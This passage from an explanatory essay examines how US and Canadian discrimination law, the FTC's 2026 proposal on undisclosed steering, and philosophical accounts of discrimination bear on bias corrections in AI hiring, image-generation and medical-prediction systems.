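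A state legislature can't make a racial preference lawful under US federal law by exempting it from a state statute. The Supreme Court has also refused to accept aims much like the two in Colorado's exemption as reasons for using race: diversity in *SFFA* and past discrimination in society at large in *Croson*. Naming these aims in the statute made the law easier to challenge because it gave the other side evidence. In Canada, a government defending an exemption benefits from stating whom it wants to help and why.

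### Popes, Vikings and surgeons

The best-known case of overcorrection was unrelated to Colorado's duty or its exemption. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted popes, Vikings, American Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various ethnicities and genders. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

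xAI cites these images as an example of what its competitors' choices lead to. But nobody lost a job or a loan because of a picture of a pope, so the images lay outside Colorado's law. They also lie outside most discrimination law, which protects people in particular dealings, such as applying for work, borrowing money, renting a home or using a service.

Gemini's users come closest to having a claim because they were customers of a service. If a generator made worse pictures for users whose names suggested that they belonged to B, that would be discrimination in providing the service, although which US statute applies might depend on the state and on whether the user pays. If it instead refused every request for a picture of a white family but accepted requests for Black families, the people depicted would have no claim because they aren't real. Users could complain that the product is bad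 or offensive, but users of all races would get the same refusal, so it would be hard for any of them to show that the company treated them worse because of their own race.

Housing advertisements are an exception. The Fair Housing Act forbids advertisements that indicate a racial preference, even through pictures alone. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), the Second Circuit allowed a claim to proceed that the newspaper had for years published housing ads in which almost all the models portraying potential customers were white. If a landlord asks a generator for pictures of happy tenants and publishes ten pictures of white families, the landlord could face a similar claim. An instruction to vary the families' race would help the landlord obey the law.

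In the United States, a government almost certainly could not go further and require varied pictures in general. A law that required some women in every set of ten surgeons would dictate the content of images, and xAI's free speech argument would fully apply. The Canadian Charter also protects expression, but governments can justify limits under section 1. In *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of a human rights provision against hate publications. But a set of ten male surgeons is far from hate speech, and a Canadian government would struggle to show that a rule about it was a proportionate limit.

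For most generated text and images, then, discrimination law neither requires nor forbids a correction, so the developer decides whether to make one. The Trump administration has tried to influence that decision in other ways.

### Conditions for selling to the government

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that are ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts outputs, and objects to manipulating how models represent race and sex. It gives Gemini's images of popes and Vikings as an example, without naming Google.

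A developer may still build ideological judgments into a model if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can show this by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In guidance published in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents about each model and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

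The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency that wants a model for historical research can insist on one that draws popes accurately, just as it can choose which books to buy. But it can't use a contract to control what the vendor does elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required organisations to adopt the government's view on prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS. A vendor can sell the government a version of its model with separate instructions and keep a different version for the public. If the vendor has only one version, the contract may in practice affect the outputs everyone gets.

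How the order applies to a hiring model is less clear. An instruction to ignore names seems neutral, since it directs the model to assess everyone by the same qualifications. An instruction to equalise selection rates would be much harder to defend under the order, and a federal agency that used it would also face strict scrutiny.

### Undisclosed steering as deception

Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told federal agencies to look for ways to oppose state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* lists three measures against state laws: a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, a proceeding at the communications regulator on a national disclosure standard, and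 a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

The FTC published its proposed statement in July 2026, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to do so. The statement relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC (2026) argues that people expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company may deceive them by distorting outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the statement as aimed at undisclosed objectives in general, with ideology as one example.

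The proposal distinguishes steering from ordinary mistakes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that "hallucinations", or made-up outputs, don't by themselves raise concerns under section 5, because they come from technical limits rather than design decisions.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that steering can be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's revised act. The company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully describing its model's aims. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that such a disclosure would have to tell users clearly, prominently and persistently that the system puts something else,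 such as compliance with state law, ahead of the accuracy they expect.

Part of this theory is ordinary consumer protection. If a vendor advertises its hiring model as the most accurate available and secretly adds eight points to every score in B, the vendor has misled the employers who buy the model, and they might also be liable for using it. Consumer law already covers false claims about products, and it would be odd to exempt this one.

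The proposal wrongly treats compliance with discrimination law as something consumers wouldn't expect. An employer that buys screening software presumably wants it to be lawful. The required disclosure that a company has put the law ahead of accuracy would also be false, and would mislead customers, if the company had found a model that was fairer and just as accurate.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that obeying a law that protects consumers isn't deceptive. EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC never showed how compliance would mislead anyone. The objection is right about compliance itself, but it is no defense for a company that obeys a state law and also lies about what its product does.

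The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects on free speech grounds. In a joint comment, EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough, that its decisions would depend on viewpoint, and that mandatory disclaimers would make the problem worse. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, conclude that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

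This is close to xAI's argument against Colorado. If a developer's choices about training and instructions are protected expression, they are protected from the FTC as well. The administration supports xAI's lawsuit on different grounds, but it also proposes to police the kind of choices that xAI calls speech. The FTC's best reply is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. That reply works if the FTC targets what a company says about its product, such as an advertisement promising neutrality. It is much weaker if the FTC infers a promise of objectivity merely because a company sells a chatbot, then treats answers it considers ideological as a breach.

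EFF also warns of "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure private companies to change what they publish. It attributes this risk to the proposal's vagueness and to its origin in Executive Order 14365, which singled out a ban on algorithmic discrimination. A cautious developer might therefore stop testing for racial bias or abandon a lawful correction, even if the FTC never brings a case.

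### Can the FTC override a state law?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. The FTC claims that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption usually requires that Congress has taken over regulation of a whole field, that a company can't obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

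If a company can correct its model as Colorado requires and satisfy the FTC by telling users, that undermines the claim that it can't obey both laws. The FTC would have to argue instead that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act. But Congress passed the Act to stop deceptive and unfair practices, and a state law against discrimination doesn't obviously interfere with that.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, thinks the established forms of implied preemption fit the FTC Act poorly, and that the proposal's discussion is so brief that it could mislead companies and courts. It suggests that the FTC may have meant only that complying with a state law is no defence to a charge of deception. That claim is easier to accept. It would leave Colorado's law in force and require companies to be honest about how they follow it.

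A policy statement also has less legal force than a statute or a binding regulation. It announces how an agency plans to use its powers, and a court can disagree. EFF argues that the FTC can't displace state AI laws when Congress has chosen not to. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Is the unsteered output the accurate one?

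Both the executive order on state laws and the FTC proposal assume that models produce truthful outputs until someone interferes. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked the FTC to drop the proposal, partly because they reject the premise that outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

xAI's own account of how developers build models supports them. xAI explains that a model fresh from its initial training may invent facts or ignore instructions, and that developers make value judgments at every later stage. Grok is no exception. Its published instructions tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well supported. xAI believes that these instructions make Grok more truthful. It may be right, but it is still steering the model.

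Research on hiring supports the same conclusion. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training made the models they tested far more responsive to applicants' qualifications. An employer that wanted accurate assessments would not choose the unsteered version.

For some requests, it isn't clear what accuracy means. Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons are women, and someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of surgeons. The unsteered model shows 5 women. After a developer adds an instruction, it shows 50. If accuracy means matching the workforce, the first result is off by 25 and the second by 20, so the instruction overcorrects but still brings the model slightly closer. An instruction that produced 30 would be better than either. But a user who wants pictures for a careers brochure may not be asking for a statistical sample.

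Steering can also make outputs less accurate. Gemini's German soldiers are a clear example, because the request was about a particular time and place. Anti-bias instructions can also lead a model to deny a real difference between groups, as the tests of difference awareness showed. Lower cut-offs for B make hiring less accurate if the original scores were sound. The FTC has a legitimate concern about cases like these when the developer hides the steering.

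But an output alone rarely shows whether steering caused an error. xAI describes a test in which a blogger asked several models whether to walk or drive to a station 100 feet away to get petrol for their car. Grok answered "Drive", because the car has to be at the pump. The others answered "Walk", and some mentioned saving fuel. xAI takes this as a sign of "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other models overlooked the need to take the car, which would be an ordinary mistake under the FTC's distinction. To establish deception, the FTC would need evidence of what the developer had instructed or trained the model to do, and ideally a comparison of the model's answers with and without that steering.

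## What makes a correction morally wrong, when it is wrong?

Philosophers mostly agree that discrimination can be a serious wrong but disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about corrections. If sorting people by race is wrong in itself, then separate cut-offs for each racial group are wrong even when they help a group with a history of exclusion. If discrimination is wrong because it keeps such groups in a subordinate position, the same cut-offs may wrong nobody.

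Alice and Adam, both from racial group A, lost interviews because of different corrections. Alice scored 71 and lost hers when the company set cut-offs of 72 for group A and 64 for racial group B. Adam lost his when the company stopped giving credit for living in the west of the city, which has nothing to do with the job. Each correction leads to interviews for about 27% of each group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* first defines discrimination in a morally neutral way, as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Alice would have kept her interview if she had belonged to B, while Adam would have lost his regardless of his group. The company therefore discriminated against Alice in the neutral sense, but it may not have wronged her.

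### The case for colour-blindness

According to the colour-blind view, people are entitled to be judged as individuals and never by race. In his concurrence in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), Justice Thomas traces this principle to Justice Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case that upheld segregation, and describes it as "the absolute equality of all citizens". In an earlier opinion, Thomas wrote that whenever a government makes race relevant to benefits or burdens, "it demeans us all". On this view, Alice has a complaint even if she soon finds a better job and nobody meant her any harm, because the company decided her case partly on a fact that she didn't choose and that has no bearing on her work.

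In *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, the philosopher Carl Cohen cites slavery and the slaughter of the Jews as proof that racial categories must never be a basis for official distinctions. He writes that Black and white people are equals, just as blondes and brunettes are, so neither can be entitled to more because of colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* quotes William Bradford Reynolds, a Justice Department official under President Reagan, who thought that a racial preference is no more morally justified when it favours Black people than when it favours white people.

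A strength of this view is that nobody has to decide which groups are disadvantaged enough to deserve help, a judgement that officials could get wrong or abuse. But its defenders must explain why race is special. *Affirmative Action, Caste, and Cultural Comparisons* points out that every law classifies people, and that equality law itself treats race discrimination differently from age discrimination. Cohen's history explains well why race is special, but the classifications he mentions were used to oppress people, and condemning a classification meant to undo their effects requires a further argument. The best such argument is probably that people who sort others by race have often been confident that their intentions were good.

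Supporters of colour-blindness can disagree about Adam. Those who object only to classification have no complaint, because the company never used his race, but those who also object to racial motives would want to know whether the company would have kept the postal code if doing so had favoured B.

### Demeaning people

Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them. To demean someone is to express that they have less moral worth than others, from a position of power over them. What an action expresses depends on history and social convention, so it can be demeaning even if the person responsible meant no insult and the victim felt none. For example, firing a woman for being a woman demeans her because employers have long treated women as inferior, while firing her for having three syllables in her surname is absurd but not demeaning.

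The company has power over Alice, but its cut-offs don't suggest that A's members are inferior. So on Hellman's account, the company probably hasn't wronged her, and its treatment of Adam is even easier to defend.

The cut-offs might demean B instead. In *Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Owen Fiss describes the objection that preferences imply that minorities can't compete on equal terms. Defenders reply that preferences respond to a group's history and imply nothing about its ability. That reply is more convincing from a company that can show its managers marked B's members down than from one that adds points without explanation.

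The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper problem for Hellman with the example of a tourist who unknowingly uses a slur. If nobody is hurt and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to see what was wrong. If somebody is hurt, the harm seems to explain the wrong better than the word's conventional meaning does. Corrections add another difficulty, because people disagree about what a correction expresses. Thomas thinks racial classification demeans everyone, while Fiss thinks a rejected white applicant can't truly claim to be stigmatised.

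### Disrespecting people

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects people's standing as persons. To respect someone as an equal, a decision-maker must try to learn their interests and must not discount those interests without justification. If the company considered what A's applicants would lose and chose the smallest correction that would work, it has taken Alice's interests seriously. But if its managers chose the same cut-offs because they despised A's members, they have wronged her.

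Eidelson's and Hellman's accounts differ on this example. On Hellman's account, the managers' private contempt is irrelevant unless the cut-offs come to express it publicly. Eidelson's account better explains what is wrong with the managers' decision, but it makes the morality of a policy depend on motives that outsiders may never discover.

Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) accepts that people should be treated as individuals but denies that this requires colour-blindness. Eidelson argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives. Respecting their autonomy requires considering relevant and reasonably available evidence of the choices by which they have shaped themselves, but it never requires ignoring other relevant facts. The US Supreme Court often says that governments must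 treat citizens as individuals and not "simply" as members of a racial class. Eidelson replies that an institution can consider both a person's choices and their race.

A decision-maker may sometimes have to consider race and sex to judge applicants fairly. Suppose a graduate school values applicants who sought out professors as mentors, because this shows initiative. Professors are more likely to respond to white men, so other applicants needed more initiative to build the same record. A committee that ignores race and sex will underestimate their initiative. Eidelson applies the same reasoning to Asian American applicants to Harvard. If school counsellors wrote them systematically worse letters, Harvard may have wronged them by failing to adjust for it.

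These examples suggest that a correction should be no larger than the error, the same limit that Ho and Xiang draw from the public-contracting cases. Even an adjustment that matched the average effect of biased ratings would be too generous to someone in B whose manager was fair, so the company should check individual ratings if it reasonably can. Dropping the postal code is easier to defend because it brings the company's judgement of Adam closer to his own record.

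Eidelson accepts that many people experience racial distinctions as disrespectful and that this might justify limiting their use. But he thinks judges who impose such limits should do so "with regret rather than indignation", because they would be accommodating a social convention, not preventing a more basic wrong.

### Keeping groups down

Supporters of anticlassification want to remove race from selection, and they see any resulting improvement in Black people's position as a welcome by-product. Fiss explains that supporters of antisubordination make that improvement their goal because they want to end caste. He calls their standard the group-disadvantaging principle. They argue that an individual's status depends largely on their group's status, and that slavery was itself done to a group.

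Under this principle, the cut-offs are acceptable because they improve B's position without making A a lower caste. The principle also goes further than the other accounts in Adam's case, because the company might have a duty to drop the postal code even if the code helped slightly to predict performance.

In *First Class*, Aleinikoff credits Fiss with explaining why helping a subordinated group differs from harming one, but reports the criticism that Fiss's theory can't easily identify which groups count as subordinated. The elderly and the poor are hard cases. Group C is also a hard case because the hiring software counts it as part of A, so raising A's cut-off improves B's position and worsens C's.

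Sophia Moreau, who criticised *Kapp* for deferring too much to governments, has a broader theory. She argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, which it can do in three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as follows:

- It can subordinate a group, leaving its members with less power, less credibility and a worse reputation than others. Apparently neutral arrangements that suit the dominant group help to maintain this.
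- It can deny someone deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices about their life without constantly having to treat a trait such as race as a cost.
- It can deny someone a basic good, meaning something they need in order to be, and be seen as, a full participant in society.

One lost interview probably doesn't wrong Alice in any of these ways. But if every employer in her field bought the same model with the same cut-offs, she might have to regard her race as a disadvantage whenever she applied for work, and might even lose access to a career. Under Moreau's theory, she could then have a complaint, although A is not a subordinated group. This is an advantage over theories based only on groups, and it is especially relevant to software that many employers share.

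Sangiovanni objects in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that Moreau never explains when and why subordination is wrong. If it is wrong because it disrespects people, her theory begins to resemble Eidelson's. If it is wrong because it harms them, her theory resembles the view of philosophers such as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argue that discrimination is worst when it adds to the harms of people already badly off. On that view, B's gain easily outweighs Alice's loss.

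All these accounts allow the company to drop a useless feature, as long as it isn't a pretext, but they disagree about Alice's case. Supporters of colour-blindness think the company wronged her. Hellman's and Moreau's theories suggest that it probably didn't, and under Eidelson's, the answer depends on how the company reached its decision. On Fiss's account, she could have a complaint of unfairness, but other considerations may outweigh it.

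### Is anyone entitled to the original result?

Alice might say that the company took her interview away. Fiss reports that some defenders of affirmative action say rejected applicants lose nothing they had a right to, since nobody has a right to be judged by grades or test scores. According to *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, others add that affirmative action reduces unfair advantages that favoured groups already have. If managers marked down B's members, some of Alice's lead came from the managers' bias. She did nothing wrong, but that doesn't entitle her to keep that part of her lead, just as someone who receives too large a tax refund through no fault of their own still has to return the excess.

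A prior promise can change this. The New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had prepared for an announced exam, so they had a reasonable complaint when the city ignored the results. Alice never saw or prepared for a cut-off.

But even if Alice had no right to an interview, she can object to the reason she didn't get one. An employer with wide discretion to dismiss staff still wrongs a woman by firing her because of her sex, although she had no right to keep the job. The argument about entitlement therefore works against Adam, who lost only an advantage he should never have had, but not against Alice, who objects that the company used her race. If her score was sound, she can add that the correction didn't remove any error in her favour.

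### Is group membership a fair stand-in for disadvantage?

The 64 cut-off applies to everyone in B, including the children of surgeons, and Alice loses her interview even if she grew up poor. One objection is that a company concerned about disadvantage should measure it directly, for example by family income.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what caused the disadvantage. If managers underrated people because they belonged to B, a surgeon's child in B may have suffered as much as any other member. If B's members have less experience because their schools were poor, membership is only a rough guide to who was disadvantaged, and the company would do better to ask which school each person attended. It could also check in its own data whether B's applicants from well-off families score as highly as A's. If they do, a lower cut-off for all of B would also help applicants who don't need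 it.

Under Fiss's principle, by contrast, if the purpose is to raise B's position as a group, a successful member contributes to that whatever their childhood was like. This explains why a program might include well-off members of B, but it gives a poor applicant from A little reason to accept the result.

The size of the preference matters too. In *Affirmative Action for Whom*, McGowan and Brest (1995) describe measures ranging from actively recruiting members of a group to counting membership as a "plus". They discuss only legal education because they think the relevant facts depend so much on context. A rough measure of disadvantage is easier to defend when deciding where to advertise than when deciding whom to reject.

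### Who should bear the cost?

Justice Powell objected to making white applicants "bear the burdens of redressing grievances not of their making". In *What Did the SFFA Court “Say to John”?*, Dean (2026) rejects the idea that all racial classifications are morally equivalent and discusses the burden in terms of reciprocal democratic sacrifice. Citizens accept losses for one another's sake, for example through taxes. But a tax usually spreads the loss widely, whereas the cut-offs impose it on 24 people.

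Those 24 scored between 70 and 72, the lowest scores in A that had earned an interview. An applicant from A with 90 points loses nothing, though they may have benefited more than the 24 from B's exclusion. The managers who wrote the biased ratings also lose nothing.

The company could instead pay for 30 more interviews than it originally planned. It would leave A's cut-off at 70, so Alice would keep her interview, and it would interview 60 people from B, which is the same share as for A, 30%. This largely meets Powell's objection at the interview stage, though the number of jobs is still limited. It doesn't satisfy a supporter of colour-blindness, because an applicant from A with 69 points would miss out while one from B with 65 would get an interview.

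There is a good case for placing the burden of correction on institutions where they can bear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the view that principles of justice apply to a society's major institutions and that reducing inequality is mainly the state's job. An employer that used biased ratings is also more directly responsible than Alice. When individuals must bear some of the burden, its size matters. Losing a job usually disrupts someone's life more than failing to get one, and Fiss observes that courts have let employers prefer Black candidates for vacancies but have been less willing to force layoffs of white workers.

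### Must a correction end?

Correcting an error needs no end date, because there is no reason to bring the error back. Nobody would expect the company to start using postal codes again after ten years. A preference is different, because the reason for it can disappear. Eidelson's argument for adjusting B's scores stops applying once managers rate everyone fairly, and Fiss's stops applying once B is no longer a subordinate group.

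*The AI Fairness Myth* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) proposes that developers deliberately favour disadvantaged groups until everyone has equal chances, measuring the results and adjusting as they go. It cites a review of 194 studies, 63% of which found that affirmative action improved outcomes for the minorities it targeted. That is some evidence that preferences can work, although a count of studies doesn't show how large the benefits were or how much they harmed others. Developers also need a definition of "equal chances" to know when to stop. If it means equal selection rates, the company may have to keep its cut-offs until schools and other employers change, which it can't control.

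Regularly checking whether the reason for a correction still holds is better than setting a fixed end date, which could arrive while managers are still biased. But organisations seldom conclude that their own programs have become unnecessary, so someone other than the program's managers should do the checking.

### Making some worse off and nobody better off

Alice lost an interview, but someone in B gained it. A correction is harder to defend if one group's loss helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that common fairness methods cause it.

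Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop lung cancer, and a system that predicts the disease identifies 80 of the white patients but only 60 of the Black patients. Its developers set it to treat doubtful cases among Black patients as high-risk. It now identifies 70 of them, but it also raises more false alarms. The developers can't accept any more false alarms, so they close the remaining gap by treating some doubtful cases among white patients as low-risk. The system now identifies 70 patients in each group. This last step causes it to miss ten more cancers and doesn't help any Black patients.

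Software can do this without anyone intending it, because a typical fairness constraint, like Meta's settlement, measures only the gap between groups. Training also optimizes for accuracy, and closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy usually means changing the least certain decisions in both groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They allowed more complex models in the Fairlearn example so that the software could distinguish between the groups. Both toolkits reduced the gap between groups partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by worsening them for the better-off one. Neither example involved a fixed number of places, so the losses could have been avoided, though the models would then have been less accurate overall. The researchers also cite work on computer vision in which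 most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because they often report only the gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates instead. A hospital could require the system to identify at least 75% of cancers in each group. The developers would then have to find better data, or the hospital would have to pay for more scans, but nobody would have a reason to lower the white patients' rate from 80%.

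One reply is that equality has some value in itself, so levelling down makes things better in one respect even if it makes them worse overall. That position is coherent, but it is a very weak reason to miss ten cancers. A more practical reply is that people with influence will demand a better system if they have to share the bad one. This might justify withdrawing a convenience, such as unlocking phones by face, until it works for everyone. The argument would need evidence that the pressure works, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers don't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down.

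Levelling down can also be an insult. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The city treated Black and white residents identically, since neither could use the pools, but the closure clearly implied that Black residents were unfit to swim with white residents. Hellman's theory better explains why this was wrong than a rule that requires only identical treatment.

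### The accounts and the law

Neither country's law applies just one of these theories. To prevent harm, legislators can forbid conduct that isn't wrong in itself. Eidelson, for example, thinks discrimination in the strict sense occurs only when a decision-maker has the victim's trait in mind, but he accepts that there can be good practical reasons to ban neutral rules with unjustified effects.

US constitutional law on race is now closest to the colour-blind view. *Putting Down* describes subordination as one of the traditional concerns of equal protection law that the Supreme Court has almost entirely replaced with colour-blindness. But Sotomayor's dissent in *SFFA* defends race-conscious means of achieving equality, and *Griggs* and *Weber* still reflect a concern for groups' actual positions. The majority in *SFFA* let universities consider how an applicant responded to racism, which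 fits Eidelson's idea that respect requires attention to people's choices. Shin (2016) argues that the rule of individual treatment limits how US law may pursue equality between groups, but doesn't replace that goal or require the law to ignore groups.

Canadian law is closer to the views of Fiss and Moreau, because a Charter claimant must show that a distinction reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage. Tarunabh Khaitan similarly argues that discrimination law across the Commonwealth aims to reduce gaps in advantage between groups without unduly burdening those who must obey it. But the Supreme Court of Canada used to require claimants to show an injury to their dignity, which is nearer to the views of Hellman and Eidelson. Section 15(2) also still protects programs because of their purpose. Alice could also complain as an individual under human rights statutes, and the company would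 then have to show that its cut-offs were a special program, even though group A has never been subordinated.
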